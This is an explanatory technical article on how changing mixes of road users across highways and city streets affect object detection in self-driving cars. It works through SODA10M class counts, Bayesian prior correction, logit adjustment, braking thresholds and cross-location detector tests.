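# Perception errors in self-driving cars when the mix of road users changes with the type of road

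## How a self-driving car recognises objects, and how the road decides what it meets

In a self-driving car, software uses data from cameras and other sensors to work out what is around the car, then operates the steering and brakes. The perception system does the first of these tasks, sorting objects into classes such as car, truck, pedestrian and cyclist. It learns to do this from examples recorded on real roads, where the mix of road users varies with the type of road. A highway carries cars and trucks but almost no pedestrians, while a city centre is full of pedestrians. On either road, the objects around the car closely resemble those from a moment earlier. A system that has learned mostly from one mix, or that keeps learning as the mix changes, can make errors that affect some road users more than others.

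### From the sensors to the brakes

A car travelling at 50 km/h covers about 14 metres each second. If a woman steps off the kerb 40 metres ahead, the car will reach her in a little under three seconds at that speed.

The car's sensors record a person in different ways. Camera images hold colour and texture, as Liu, Yurtsever and colleagues (2024) explain in *A Survey on Autonomous Driving Datasets*, but low light, rain, fog and glare degrade them. Lidar, which measures distance with laser beams, gives precise positions, but its points are sparser at longer range. Radar works well in bad weather and measures speed, but is too coarse to show much of an object's shape.

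An object detector then draws a box around each object in the image or lidar scan and gives it a class and a confidence score. For the woman, the output might be "pedestrian, 0.62". Engineers set a threshold, and the software discards every detection that scores below it. A threshold of 0.5 keeps this detection, but on a darker evening she might score 0.45 and the software would discard it. A lower threshold would keep it but also let through more false alarms, which can make the car brake unnecessarily.

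A single detection box gives a person's position but not her speed or direction. The system gets these by tracking, which gives each object a consistent identifier from frame to frame so that its successive positions can be compared. The usual method, according to *To New Beginnings* (2025), a survey of perception software, is to feed the detector's boxes into a separate tracker that matches new boxes to old ones. A prediction module then forecasts the person's path from her past movement, which is why *End-to-End Learning vs. Modular Architectures* (2026) calls tracking essential to prediction. *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (2026) describes the next steps in the classical design, where a planning module computes a safe trajectory for the car and a control layer converts it into steering, throttle and brake commands.

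Missing an object disrupts tracking and planning, while assigning it the wrong class mainly affects the forecast of its movement. If the detector misses the woman, the tracker has nothing to follow and the planner computes a path as if she were not there. A single missed frame may matter little, since the tracker can briefly carry her position forward. Several misses in a row can break the track, and a new track starts with no history from which to estimate her speed. If the detector finds her but classifies her as a cyclist, the car may well still avoid her as an obstacle. The error then affects the forecast, because a cyclist is likely to ride along the lane and a pedestrian to cross it.

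Later modules can do little to correct such errors because modular designs typically pass on only a few descriptors, such as position and velocity. *Li-ViP3D++* (2026) finds that there is not yet a proven, practical way for these designs to stop errors from spreading and accumulating across stages in real time.

Current commercial systems have moved some way from this design. The robotaxi company Waymo writes in *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) that the industry's early systems had one module for detecting pedestrians and another for tracking cars, and that it now prefers fewer, larger models. Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026) reports the same change, along with the company's doubts about relying on a single "end-to-end" model. The larger models still perform the earlier modules' functions. In Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe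 AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025), an encoder combines camera, lidar and radar data over time and outputs objects, a decoder predicts what other road users will do and generates a trajectory, and a separate layer checks that trajectory before the car follows it. Waymo says the explicit list of objects makes this check possible. A pedestrian missing from the list would therefore seem to weaken the check too, unless the check has other inputs.

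### What training takes for granted

A detector learns from labelled data, which are recorded scenes where people or other software have drawn boxes around the objects and named them. Training adjusts the model's parameters until its output matches the labels. The standard theory assumes that the examples are drawn independently from one fixed distribution ("i.i.d.") and that future examples will come from the same distribution. Engineers can come close to this in the laboratory by shuffling their images, but a car on the road receives images in the order of the drive.

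Verwimp, Yang and colleagues (2022), in *CLAD*, a benchmark for models that go on learning from new data, offer a compact way to write this down. They imagine the complete set of all objects in the world with their correct labels. Any dataset is a sample from it, and the context in which someone gathers the data determines what gets into the sample. The notation is

P(x, y | c)

where x is an object's appearance, y its class and c the context, such as the type of road, the hour or the weather. The whole expression is the probability of meeting an object of that appearance and class in that context. Training on i.i.d. data amounts to holding c constant.

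The expression splits into two factors:

P(x, y | c) = P(y | c) × P(x | y, c)

P(y | c) is the class prior, the share of each class among the objects the car meets in context c. P(x | y, c) describes how members of a class look in that context.

The class prior matters most when an object is hard to make out. Suppose a pedestrian is five times as likely as a roadside post to produce a certain dim upright shape. Where pedestrians and posts are equally common, the shape has an 83% chance of being a pedestrian. Where posts outnumber pedestrians a hundred to one, the chance is only about 5%. A model trained on the second kind of road can learn that prior and will then tend to mistake dim pedestrians for posts on the first kind. The prior hardly matters when the view is clear, because the appearance can favour "pedestrian" by a million to one, which no realistic prior will overturn. Verwimp and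 colleagues assume that the label of a given input x never changes. That assumption is less safe for a blur that two kinds of object could have produced than for a clear image. The arithmetic above gives the direction of the error, but only a test can establish its size in a real detector.

Developers can build in a skewed prior by accident. In *AI, Machine Learning and Regulation* (2025), the International Transport Forum, an intergovernmental body, describes how a company might test its cars mainly in a neighbourhood where operating costs are low, and so collect data that don't represent the places where the cars will work. The Forum raises this as a risk but does not measure it.

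### Four things that one drive mixes together

The current understanding of this subject comes from two 2022 papers. Gong, Jeong and colleagues, who were working on models that adapt during use, observed in *NOTE* that a self-driving car meets mostly cars on the highway, while pedestrians and bikes become visible downtown. Verwimp and colleagues, who work on continual learning (training a model on new material without losing the old), independently noted that context changes how often a class appears, and also gave the example of a highway having fewer pedestrians.

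An imagined drive shows what the remark contains. A car spends the early afternoon on a highway and reaches a city centre at dusk. Out of every thousand objects it meets:

| Class | Highway, afternoon | City centre, dusk |
|---|---|---|
| Car | 890 | 640 |
| Truck | 105 | 59 |
| Pedestrian | 4 | 300 |
| Tricycle | 1 | 1 |

Tricycles are rare everywhere. Ten thousand training objects from either road, or from both, will include about ten tricycles, and knowing the type of road does not help. This problem would remain even if the data were perfectly shuffled and the mix of road users never changed.

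Pedestrians are rare on highways and common in cities. This is an example of label shift, in which the class priors (how common each class is) change between two settings while each class keeps the same appearance. One could isolate label shift by photographing both roads at noon, cropping out the objects and shuffling the crops from each road. Pedestrians would then look the same in both sets and appear in random order, so only the share of each class would differ.

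In appearance shift, objects look different but the class priors (how common each type of object is) stay the same. Dusk causes this by making objects look darker and less distinct. A street corner with the same traffic at noon and after nightfall would show appearance shift in isolation.

Temporal correlation is the tendency of objects met close together in time to belong to the same classes. For example, during an hour on one city street, the light might be constant and pedestrians might make up 30% of the objects, as they did in training. The pedestrians cross in bursts when the signal changes, and between bursts there are only cars. Shuffling the hour's images would remove the correlation without changing any image or the number of objects in each class.

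In real driving, label shift (a change in how often each kind of object appears) and appearance shift (a change in how objects look) usually occur together. Verwimp and colleagues note that pedestrians become scarcer at night as well as on the highway, so darkness brings both shifts. A detector may miss pedestrians after dark because they are hard to see or because its night-time training images contained few of them, and a falling score alone is not enough to identify the cause.

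Inconsistent terminology makes these distinctions harder to follow. Gong and colleagues use "temporally correlated" for any stream whose distribution changes over time, which includes both the exit from the highway and the bursts at the crossing. *On the Learnability of Test-Time Adaptation* (2026) defines distribution shift as the global change in a stream and temporal correlation as the local dependence between neighbouring items. *UniTTA* (2024) distinguishes temporal correlation from imbalance. *Temporal Test-Time Adaptation with State-Space Models* (2024) describes test images sorted by class as an extreme label shift, although sorting also creates temporal correlation. Its results show why the distinctions matter. On Yearbook, a two-class image set whose appearance changes over the decades, every adaptation method in the paper did well while the classes stayed balanced. After the images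 were sorted, only the methods that adjust the classifier improved on the unadapted model.

### Scores that can hide a missing class

In a test with 950 cars and 50 pedestrians, a detector could find and correctly name every car, raise no false alarms, and miss every pedestrian. Its overall accuracy would still be 95%, because it handled 950 of the 1,000 objects correctly.

Recall, the share of the objects of a class that the detector finds, reveals the failure because it is 100% for cars and zero for pedestrians. Mean class accuracy also reveals it. This measure is the average of the accuracies for each class, so a rare class counts as much as a common one, and here it is 50%. If the same detector is used on a street with 700 cars and 300 pedestrians, its overall accuracy falls to 70% although the model has not changed, while its mean class accuracy stays at 50%. A drop in overall accuracy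 between two roads can thus come entirely from the change in class priors.

Verwimp and colleagues test their classifiers at several moments during training and average over those moments as well:

AMCA = (1 / (|T| × C)) × Σ A(t, c)

Here A(t, c) is the accuracy on class c at test time t, C is the number of classes, |T| is the number of test times, and the sum runs over all classes and test times. A drawback of equal weighting is that when a test contains only five tricycles, a single mistake changes the accuracy for that class by 20 percentage points.

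Recall does not account for false alarms, so a detector could get perfect recall by drawing boxes everywhere. Precision is the share of a detector's boxes that are correct, so it falls with each false alarm. Average precision combines the two for one class on a scale from 0 to 100. Suppose four pedestrians are present and the detector outputs four boxes. Ranked from most to least confident, the boxes are right, right, wrong and right. Precision is 1 at the first and second correct boxes, and 3/4 at the third correct box, because one of the four boxes so far was wrong. The detector never finds the fourth pedestrian, so precision there is counted as 0. The average of 1, 1, 0.75 and 0 is about 0.69, or 69 points. Averaging over classes gives mean average precision, or mAP.

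No box fits an object perfectly, so there also has to be a rule for when a detection counts as correct. A common rule, which Verwimp and colleagues use, is to divide the area where the detector's box and the true box overlap by the total area they cover, and to count the detection as correct if the result is at least 0.5. Two boxes of the same size and shape, one shifted sideways by a third of its width, score exactly 0.5 and just pass.

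### Frozen, retrained and adapting models

How a change of road can affect a model depends on when the model's parameters can change. A frozen model's parameters stay fixed while the car is driving, so the order in which the car meets objects cannot alter what the model has learned. Label shift and appearance shift can still cause errors. Order may still affect the model's output through short-term memory, as in Waymo's encoder, which combines sensor data over time.

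Engineers can replace one frozen model with another. Verwimp and colleagues describe a cycle in which a team hears that the system fails in snow or does not detect tricycles, collects new data and retrains the model from scratch, then hears of failures in cities where nobody collected data. Waymo describes a largely automated version, in which software flags poor driving and labels the relevant data. The company issues a new release only after simulation and a safety review, which implies that the model stays fixed during any one trip. *AdaptAV* (2026) explains that ordinary cars receive a new model at a service visit or over the air. It proposes a faster loop, in which a larger model in the cloud uses the car's latest images to keep updating the model on board.

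Test-time adaptation goes further by updating a trained model during use, based on the unlabelled data it receives. Many methods adapt to the latest batch of data, commonly 64 items. On the highway in the imagined drive, only about one in four batches of 64 objects would contain a pedestrian, even if pedestrians appeared independently of one another. In the city centre, a batch would contain about 19 pedestrians. Gong and colleagues warned that a model adapting to such batches may overfit to the classes present at the time, and tested this on data that included driving images.

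The International Transport Forum worries that AI code may rewrite itself after certification and so invalidate the certificate. This concern applies much more to a model that keeps adapting than to the release procedure Waymo describes. UNECE's *Considerations on Artificial Intelligence in the context of road vehicles* (2024), a United Nations guidance document, recommends that software updates should not significantly modify certified functions without renewed certification. In 2023, CLEPA and OICA, which represent parts suppliers and vehicle makers respectively, presented their *Industry Position on usage of AI Machine Learning* to a UN working party. In the discussion, the French expert welcomed the principle that developers should validate software and then freeze it. The expert from the International Telecommunication Union advised the group to consider a general ban on online learning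 in vehicles.

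## How object counts differ between city streets and highways in the SODA10M dataset

Verwimp and colleagues counted the objects of each class on city streets, country roads and highways in images from SODA10M, a public dataset of road scenes from Chinese cities. Their counts give measured class priors for each type of road and show how much those priors can change from one set of days to another.

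### The images and their selection

Taxi drivers in 32 cities recorded the scenes in *SODA10M* (Han, Liang and colleagues, 2021). Each driver mounted a phone or dash camera at the rear-view mirror, facing straight ahead, and kept one image every 10 seconds, or about every 140 metres at 50 km/h. The team selected 10 million of the 100 million images, with a fairly even spread of conditions, and tagged each with the weather, time of day and road type. In another 20,000 images, annotators drew a labelled box around every pedestrian, cyclist, car, truck, tram and tricycle.

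The labelled images are not a random sample of driving. Highways make up about 12% of the unlabelled images but nearly half of the labelled validation and test images. The original training set contains no highways, because Han and colleagues wanted to test how well detectors cope with unfamiliar conditions. All 5,000 of its images show Shanghai city streets on clear days, and *Dual-Curriculum Teacher for Domain-Inconsistent Object Detection in Autonomous Driving* (2022) reports that they contain 41,110 boxes. The number of highway images therefore can't be used to estimate how much time taxis spend on highways. The mix of classes within the highway images is more informative, provided that nobody chose the images for the objects in them.

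Verwimp and colleagues divided the labelled images differently, to test models that learn from images in the order a car records them. They cut out each object, padded it to a square and shrank it to 32 by 32 pixels. They left out partly hidden objects and those covering fewer than 1,024 pixels in the original image. The training set has 22,249 objects from 3,841 images, which taxis recorded over three days and three nights in November 2019.

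| Class | City street | Country road | Highway |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian | 2,278 | 110 | 7 |
| Cyclist | 1,448 | 361 | 21 |
| Car | 4,541 | 902 | 4,845 |
| Truck | 1,668 | 192 | 4,541 |
| Tram or bus | 662 | 21 | 431 |
| Tricycle | 202 | 4 | 15 |
| All objects | 10,799 | 1,590 | 9,860 |

Pedestrians make up 21.1% of the objects on city streets but 0.07% on highways, and cyclists fall from 13.4% to 0.2%. Trucks offset most of that drop, rising from 15% to 46%, while the share of cars changes little. Country roads have a smaller share of pedestrians than city streets, at 6.9%, but a larger share of cyclists, at 22.7%.

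These are counts of sightings, so the same road user can be counted several times. For example, a taxi in slow traffic may photograph the same truck for minutes. Verwimp and colleagues note that consecutive batches of their data are full of cars and show the same objects again from slightly different angles.

### What the counts do to an ambiguous sighting

Bayes' rule gives the effect of such a prior on a single sighting. For two classes it is simplest in terms of odds:

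P(pedestrian | x) / P(car | x) = [P(x | pedestrian) / P(x | car)] × [P(pedestrian) / P(car)]

The left side is the odds that an object with appearance x is a pedestrian rather than a car. The first factor on the right is the strength of the visual evidence, or how much more often pedestrians have that appearance than cars do. The second is the prior odds, which come from the counts.

In the city, the prior odds that an object is a pedestrian rather than a car are 2,278 to 4,541, or about 1 to 2. On the highway they are 7 to 4,845, or 1 to 692, which is about 347 times lower. If a shape is 100 times as likely to come from a pedestrian as from a car, the odds in the city become about 50 to 1, a 98% probability that it is a pedestrian. On the highway, the same pixels give odds of 0.14 to 1, a probability of 13%. For "pedestrian" to be the more likely answer, the evidence must favor it by more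 than 2 to 1 in the city and more than 692 to 1 on the highway.

These percentages are calculated rather than measured by testing a model. A model trained on all three types of road would learn the pooled odds of 2,395 pedestrians to 10,288 cars, which give 96% for the same shape. It would come closer to the highway figure only if it had been trained mostly on highway images or could recognise the type of road from the surroundings.

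Detectors mistake pedestrians for cyclists more often than for cars. In *2nd Place Solution for SODA10M Challenge 2021*, Acharya and Kanan (2021) broke down the errors of a detector they had trained on SODA10M images. It misclassified pedestrians as cyclists 208 times and as cars 5 times. The prior odds of pedestrian to cyclist change much less between roads than those of pedestrian to car, from 1.6 to 1 in the city to 1 to 3 on the highway. Evidence favoring "pedestrian" by 100 to 1 would settle the classification on either road. But if the evidence favors "pedestrian" by only 2 to 1, which is plausible for a person half in shadow, the probability of "pedestrian" is 76% in the city and 40% on the highway, so the label changes to "cyclist" on the highway.

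The more dangerous confusion is between a pedestrian and the background, and Verwimp and colleagues' counts cannot provide a prior for it. They cover only objects that annotators boxed, not the posts, shadows and bushes that a detector must reject. These probably outnumber pedestrians on every road, and by far more on highways, but how much more is unknown.

### An unstable highway prior

Seven pedestrians is a very small sample for estimating a prior. Verwimp and colleagues also counted the objects in their validation and test images, most of which were taken on other days. The table shows the effect of the same 100-to-1 evidence in each set.

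| Images | Pedestrians among highway objects | Share | Probability on the highway | Probability in the city |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training | 7 of 9,860 | 0.07% | 13% | 98% |
| Validation | 19 of 2,754 | 0.7% | 61% | 97% |
| Test | 520 of 15,178 | 3.4% | 87% | 97% |

The share of pedestrians on highways is 48 times higher in the test images than in the training images, while the share on city streets is nearly the same in both. On highways, the same shape is probably a car in the training images and probably a pedestrian in the test images.

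Ordinary sampling error does not explain this difference. If the highway objects were independent, a count of 7 pedestrians would be compatible with a true share between about 0.03% and 0.15%, and the shares in the other two sets are far outside that range. But the objects are not independent. A single road crew, or a queue at a toll plaza, could appear in many images and add dozens of pedestrians to the count. The tag "highway" may also cover different kinds of road, some with pavements beside them. The published counts are not enough to tell which explanation is correct.

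All of these figures come from only a few days of driving. The training images were taken on four dates in one month. The test images were taken on eight dates between October 2018 and November 2019, and 15 October 2018 alone accounts for 37% of their objects. The comparison is therefore between two small sets of drives, possibly in different cities and on different highways. It shows that a highway prior based on a few days can be badly wrong for other days, but it does not establish the typical share of pedestrians on Chinese highways.

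Verwimp and colleagues expected fewer pedestrians at night, and in their training images pedestrians do fall from 11.8% of objects by day to 7.9% by night. In the test images, however, they rise from 7.5% by day to 16.4% by night. A likely reason is that city streets account for about two thirds of the night-time images in SODA10M's test set but only 37% of the daytime ones, according to Han and colleagues' figures. A night-time pedestrian share taken from one set would mislead a developer who used it on the other, because it reflects the type of road more than the time of day.

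Verwimp and colleagues write that this test set has 69,881 objects, but their breakdowns by road type and by date both add up to 46,915. The larger number is the total for their separate detection test, which uses whole images, and it matches Han and colleagues' count of objects in SODA10M's test images. The shares above are based on the breakdowns.

Comparing the two totals also gives a rough idea of the effect of removing small and hidden objects. The smaller set has 88% as many pedestrians as the detection set but only 62% as many cars, so pedestrians make up 11.3% of its objects, compared with 8.6% in the detection set. The removal may have caused this, perhaps because parked and queuing cars often hide one another. The sets must also differ in some other way, because the smaller one has slightly more tricycles (174 against 162).

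The pedestrian share also differs between training and test images in the detection data, which include small and partly hidden objects. On daytime highways without rain, pedestrians were 30 of 10,173 objects in the training images (0.3%) and 569 of 18,664 in the test images (3.0%). This is a tenfold gap, compared with 48-fold when those objects are left out. Whatever its effect on the shares, leaving them out is a problem because the counts by road type then miss many distant or half-hidden people. The prior matters most for these people because the visual evidence for them is weakest.

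### Correcting a model for a new prior

If engineers know the class priors in both places, they can adjust a trained model's output without retraining it. Saerens, Latinne and Decaestecker (2002), in *Adjusting the Outputs of a Classifier to New a Priori Probabilities*, give the standard formula:

P_new(y | x) = w(y) × P_old(y | x) / Σ w(k) × P_old(k | x), with w(y) = P_new(y) / P_old(y)

Here P_old(y | x) is the model's output, w(y) is the ratio of the new prior to the old one for class y, and the sum over all classes k makes the results add up to 1.

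A model trained in the city might output 98% pedestrian and 2% car for the shape. To adjust this output for the highway, each class's probability is multiplied by a weight, which is the class's highway share divided by its city share. Counting only pedestrians and cars, the pedestrians' share drops from 33.4% to 0.14%, for a weight of 0.0043, and the cars' share rises from 66.6% to 99.9%, for a weight of 1.5. Multiplying gives 0.0042 for "pedestrian" and 0.029 for "car", and rescaling these to sum to 1 gives 13% for "pedestrian", as in the direct calculation.

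The new priors are often unknown. Saerens and colleagues estimate them from the new, unlabelled data with the EM algorithm. It starts from the training priors, corrects every output with them, and averages the corrected outputs to get a better estimate of the priors. It then repeats these steps with the new estimate until the estimate stops changing.

They tested this on artificial data with two classes that were equally common in training. When one class made up only 10% of the new data, the procedure estimated its share at 14.7%, and accuracy rose from 90.1% to 93.6%, close to the 94.0% that the true prior would have given. On medical records of diabetes patients, accuracy rose from 67.4% to 76.3%. Latinne et al. (2001) found in *Adjusting the Outputs of a Classifier to New a Priori Probabilities May Significantly Improve Classification Accuracy* that the correction raised the classification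 rate by 5.8% in labelling maps from remote sensing. As in driving, the mix of classes in that task depends on the area in view.

Estimating the prior is much harder on a highway. The rarest class in Saerens and colleagues' tests was 10% of the data, and their estimate for it was too high by 4.7 percentage points. That error is 66 times pedestrians' share of the objects in the highway training images. The procedure also needs a large enough sample of new data, and a moving car can use only the objects it has encountered recently. At the training rate of one pedestrian in about 1,400 highway objects, roughly half of all samples of 1,000 objects would contain no pedestrians. The estimated prior for pedestrians would then fall towards zero just before it was needed. The same could happen to a lesser extent in a city, between groups of people at a crossing.

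Correcting with the wrong prior can do more harm than leaving the model alone. Suppose engineers had applied the highway prior from the November training images on the test days. The corrected model would have labelled an object a pedestrian only when the evidence exceeded 692 to 1, but with the test days' priors the threshold should have been 15 to 1. It would have labelled every pedestrian between those two values a car, although "pedestrian" was the more likely answer. An uncorrected city model, with its threshold of 2 to 1, would have detected those pedestrians but raised more false alarms. In tests by Saerens and colleagues, adjusting for a change that had not happened lowered accuracy slightly, from 87.0% to 86.9%. They recommend correcting only if a statistical test shows that the priors have clearly changed. But that test treats the observations as independent, so repeated images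 of one truck, taken by a taxi stuck behind it, could trigger a correction.

One of the formula's two other assumptions is that the model's outputs are reasonable probabilities, but neural networks are often overconfident. Acharya and Kanan found that their detector gave many objects scores near 1, so they had to soften the scores. If a city model outputs 99.99% where the evidence supports only 98%, the highway correction lowers the output to 97%, when it should be 13%.

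The formula also assumes that each class looks the same in both places. *Long-Tail Learning with Foundation Model* (2023) argues that this assumption is hardest to rely on for rare classes, because a model with few examples generalises poorly to new ones. Seven highway pedestrians are too few for a model to learn what people on highways look like. If people there tend to wear reflective vests or crouch beside a wheel, the visual evidence will be wrong, and changing the prior will not correct it.

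Another approach avoids having to guess the new prior. In logit adjustment, Menon, Jayasumana and colleagues (2020), in *Long-Tail Learning via Logit Adjustment*, start from a model's raw score for each class, its logit, and subtract a term that is larger for common classes. The model then chooses the class with the highest value of

f_y(x) − τ log π_y

where f_y(x) is the raw score for class y, π_y is the share of that class in the training data, and τ is a setting, 1 in the ideal case, which engineers tune when the model's probabilities are unreliable. For a model trained on the highway counts, this raises the score for "pedestrian" by 6.5 relative to "car", which is the natural logarithm of 692. It cancels the learned prior, so the 100-to-1 shape comes out at 99% on any road.

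Menon and colleagues show that this rule is the best one for maximizing mean class accuracy. They can also build the adjustment into training. They prefer both versions to the older method of giving rare classes more weight in training, which has little effect once a model fits all its training examples.

The adjustment needs only the training prior, which engineers can get by counting the training labels. The model may have learned a slightly different prior, so *Prior2Posterior* (2024) uses one computed from the trained model's outputs instead. This gained between 0.2 and 1.7 percentage points on two image collections with many rare classes.

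Treating all classes as equally common reduces accuracy on a highway. If glare or an odd angle made one car in a hundred look more like a pedestrian than a car, the highway training objects would yield about 48 false pedestrians, compared with 7 real ones. Saerens and colleagues mention a more cautious alternative, the min-max criterion, which uses the decision rule for the least favourable mix of classes and so needs no estimate of the actual mix. It too loses some accuracy when the actual mix is more favourable.

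### Braking at a low probability

Even if the probability that an object is a person is only 13%, the car may still need to brake, because hitting a person is far worse than braking unnecessarily. Choosing the most likely class is the right rule only if all errors are equally bad. *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) covers the general problem of making the best decision when errors carry different penalties.

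For a single choice between braking and not braking, let p be the probability that a pedestrian is in the way. Driving on has an expected cost of p × C_miss, where C_miss is the cost of hitting someone. Braking has an expected cost of (1 − p) × C_false, where C_false is the cost of a needless stop. Braking is the better choice when p is above

p* = C_false / (C_false + C_miss)

If missing a pedestrian is 100 times as bad as stopping needlessly, the car should brake whenever the probability of a pedestrian is above about 1%, so it should brake at 13%. It should still brake at 13% if a miss is only seven times as bad. For most plausible values of this ratio, the low highway prior would therefore change how the car labels the object but not whether it should brake.

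This works only if the decision-making software receives the 13%. A detector that discards everything scoring below 0.5 has already made the decision as if both errors were equally serious.

Engineers also can't set the braking threshold as low as they like. Hard braking at highway speed can cause a rear-end collision, so a needless stop is worse there than on a slow city street, and the threshold should be higher. If a missed pedestrian were treated as 1,000 times worse than a needless stop, the car would brake whenever the odds of a pedestrian exceeded 1 to 1,000. The training prior already puts those odds at 1 to 692, so the car would brake constantly, even for shapes that pedestrians and cars were equally likely to produce.

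Slowing gently and looking again is a less drastic response to a doubtful shape. If a second image gave another likelihood ratio of 100 to 1, independent of the first, the probability on the highway would rise from 13% to 94%. The real gain will be smaller, because images taken a fraction of a second apart are rarely independent. The same shadow or unusual posture will usually be in both.

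## Detectors trained in one kind of place and tested in another

The SODA10M counts show the mix of road users on each type of road, but not how a detector performs when that mix changes. To find out, researchers train a detector in one kind of place and test it in another without retraining it. Two early tests, from 2018 and 2019, found clear differences between places. Most of those differences have more likely explanations than a change in class priors.

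### San Francisco and the suburbs

Sun, Kretzschmar and colleagues (2019), in *Scalability in Perception for Autonomous Driving*, presented the Waymo Open Dataset, a collection of 20-second scenes that Waymo's cars recorded with cameras and lidar. They divided the scenes into San Francisco and suburban, which combined Phoenix and Mountain View. San Francisco had 409 training scenes and the suburban group had 389, but the San Francisco scenes contained about 2.0 million pedestrian boxes and the suburban ones only 210,000. The vehicle counts were much closer, at 2.9 million and 1.9 million.

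The team trained PointPillars, a lidar detector, on data from each place and from both together, then tested every version in each place. They scored the versions by average precision, with an extra penalty for misjudging which way an object is facing.

| Tested in | Class | Trained on San Francisco | Trained on suburbs | Trained on both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| San Francisco | Vehicle | 49.2 | 42.5 | 50.3 |
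| San Francisco | Pedestrian | 47.6 | 29.7 | 46.0 |
| Suburbs | Vehicle | 36.7 | 44.0 | 45.3 |
| Suburbs | Pedestrian | 19.9 | 20.6 | 25.7 |

For vehicles, the detector trained in the other place scored about 7 points below the local one in both San Francisco and the suburbs. For pedestrians, the gap was 17.9 points in San Francisco (according to the paper's table, but 19.8 in its text) and only 0.7 points in the suburbs.

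Sun and colleagues suggest that the suburban data may have contained too few pedestrians. If so, the suburban detector was trained on local streets but with few examples of people, while the San Francisco detector was trained on ten times as many people but on different streets. These offsetting disadvantages would explain why the two detectors scored about the same in the suburbs. Training on data from both places removed both disadvantages and gave the best suburban score.

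Another experiment in the same paper supports this explanation. The team trained the detector on random slices of the whole training set, and its pedestrian score fell from 43.0 with all the data to 27.7 with a tenth of it. That tenth contains about 220,000 pedestrian boxes, almost as many as the suburban set. The loss of 15.3 points is close to the 17.9 points the detector lost in San Francisco when trained on suburban data, even though the slice came from the same mix of cities as the full set. The comparison is rough, because the slice also had far fewer scenes and vehicles than the suburban set.

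The dataset's 2.8 million pedestrian boxes belong to about 23,000 people, or roughly 120 boxes each. At that rate, the suburban training set would contain only about 1,700 different pedestrians.

In the suburbs, the San Francisco detector scored 7.3 points lower on vehicles than the local one, even though it had trained on a million more vehicle boxes. A shortage of examples therefore cannot explain the gap. The vehicles, or the streets around them, must have looked different in the lidar data.

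An effect of the class prior is harder to find in these results. Pedestrians made up 41% of the pedestrians and vehicles in the San Francisco training data and 10% in the suburbs. But the team seems to have trained separate models for the two classes, so this ratio could not have made a model choose "vehicle" over "pedestrian". The prior that mattered was the frequency of pedestrians relative to the background, which nobody counted here or in SODA10M. Adding the suburban scenes to the San Francisco training data did lower the pedestrian score in San Francisco by 1.6 points, despite the extra examples. This hints at an effect, since the added scenes had few pedestrians and could have made the model less likely to detect them, but a difference this small could also be chance.

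The number of pedestrians per frame can also change a detector's score without changing how well it finds them. San Francisco's test scenes had about 25 pedestrians per frame and the suburban ones about 4.5. If a detector found 80% of them in both places and raised two false alarms per frame, its precision would be 91% in San Francisco and 64% in the suburbs. Scores are therefore directly comparable only between detectors tested in the same place.

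### City and non-city images

*BDD100K* (Yu, Chen and colleagues, 2018) presents a dataset of 100,000 dashcam videos from drivers in New York, the San Francisco Bay Area and other parts of the United States. Annotators labelled one frame from each video, so the images are not near-copies of one another. Each image has a tag for the type of scene, such as city street, residential area or highway. The dataset has about as many night-time videos as daytime ones. The training images contain an average of 1.2 people each, compared with 7.0 in Cityscapes, a dataset from German cities. Yu and colleagues attribute the lower figure to highways and other non-city scenes.

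Three detectors were each trained on 30,000 images: one on city streets, one on everywhere else and one on a random mix. The scores are average precision over all ten classes in the dataset, using a stricter measure that also takes into account how tightly the boxes fit.

| Training images | Tested on city images | Tested on non-city images |
|---|---|---|
| City | 29.5 | 26.5 |
| Non-city | 24.9 | 24.3 |
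| Random mix | 28.7 | 26.6 |

The non-city detector came last on non-city images, so matching the local mix of road users does not appear to be the main advantage. A likely reason for its poor result is that open roads have fewer objects than busy streets, so it had fewer examples to learn from in the same number of images.

The city detector scored 3.0 points lower overall outside the city, but less than one point lower within each object size. Its score fell from 14.4 to 13.5 on small objects, from 32.8 to 32.1 on medium ones, and from 47.2 to 47.0 on large ones. The detector trained on the random mix scored 2.1 points lower overall outside the city, even though it did slightly better there on small and large objects. This pattern suggests a cause other than the unfamiliar setting. The simplest explanation is that non-city images contain a larger share of small objects, which are hard to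 detect anywhere. The breakdown does not prove this, because the scores are averaged over classes and each size group may contain a different mix of classes.

Lighting had a larger effect than the type of place. In a parallel test, a detector trained on daytime images scored 7.0 points lower at other times (23.6) than by day (30.6). A comparison between two places could therefore be misleading if one set of images had more night driving. None of these scores is for pedestrians alone, and "non-city" covers quiet residential streets as well as highways.

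### How to isolate the class prior

Distance alone can produce a large gap in detection rates between two kinds of road, even if a detector works equally well on both at any given distance. In Sun and colleagues' main test, average precision for pedestrians was 68.6 within 30 metres and 37.9 beyond 50 metres. For example, a detector might find 90% of nearby pedestrians and 40% of distant ones on every road. It would then find 80% of all pedestrians in a city where 80% of them are nearby, but only 50% on a highway where 20% are nearby.

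Objects that block the view have a similar effect. About half of the labelled objects in BDD100K are partly hidden. *PAVE* (2025), another driving dataset, reports lower scores for motorcycles and bicycles than for larger or more common objects, and attributes the lower scores mainly to objects being far away or partly hidden.

A fair test would compare similar pedestrians on each type of road. For each pedestrian on a highway, researchers would find one in a city with about the same height in pixels, the same visible fraction of the body and similar light. They would then measure recall on each type of road at the same confidence threshold. They should report false alarms per image separately, because precision depends on how many pedestrians there are to find.

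Researchers could also compare recall at every object size instead of using matched pairs. *A Real-Time Bike-Pedestrian Safety System with Wide-Angle Perception and Evaluation Testbed* (2026) includes a curve of recall against the area an object covers in the image, for a camera at an intersection. If researchers plotted one such curve for highways and one for cities, a difference in recall at the same size could not be due to size.

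Matching the test pedestrians would still not separate the effect of the prior from the effects of unfamiliar clothing, postures or surroundings. To do that, the researchers would have to change only the prior in training. They could train several detectors on the same 5,000 pedestrians, adding a few pedestrian-free images from the same roads for some detectors and many for others. They would need to train each version several times to show how much the scores vary by chance.

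If the detectors trained on many empty images missed more of the matched pedestrians, the prior would be the likely cause. If they missed more on every road, that would suggest they had learned one overall prior. If they missed more only on highways, they had probably learned to recognise the type of road and expect few people there. If the gap between the roads stayed the same however many empty images the detectors trained on, that would suggest the cause was appearance or context shortcuts, in which a model relies on an object's usual surroundings.

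The test would also need about 300 different pedestrians on each type of road to tell a recall of 80% from one of 70% with the usual statistical confidence. Three hundred bounding boxes from a few people would not be enough, because a detector that misses someone in one frame will often miss the same person in the next.

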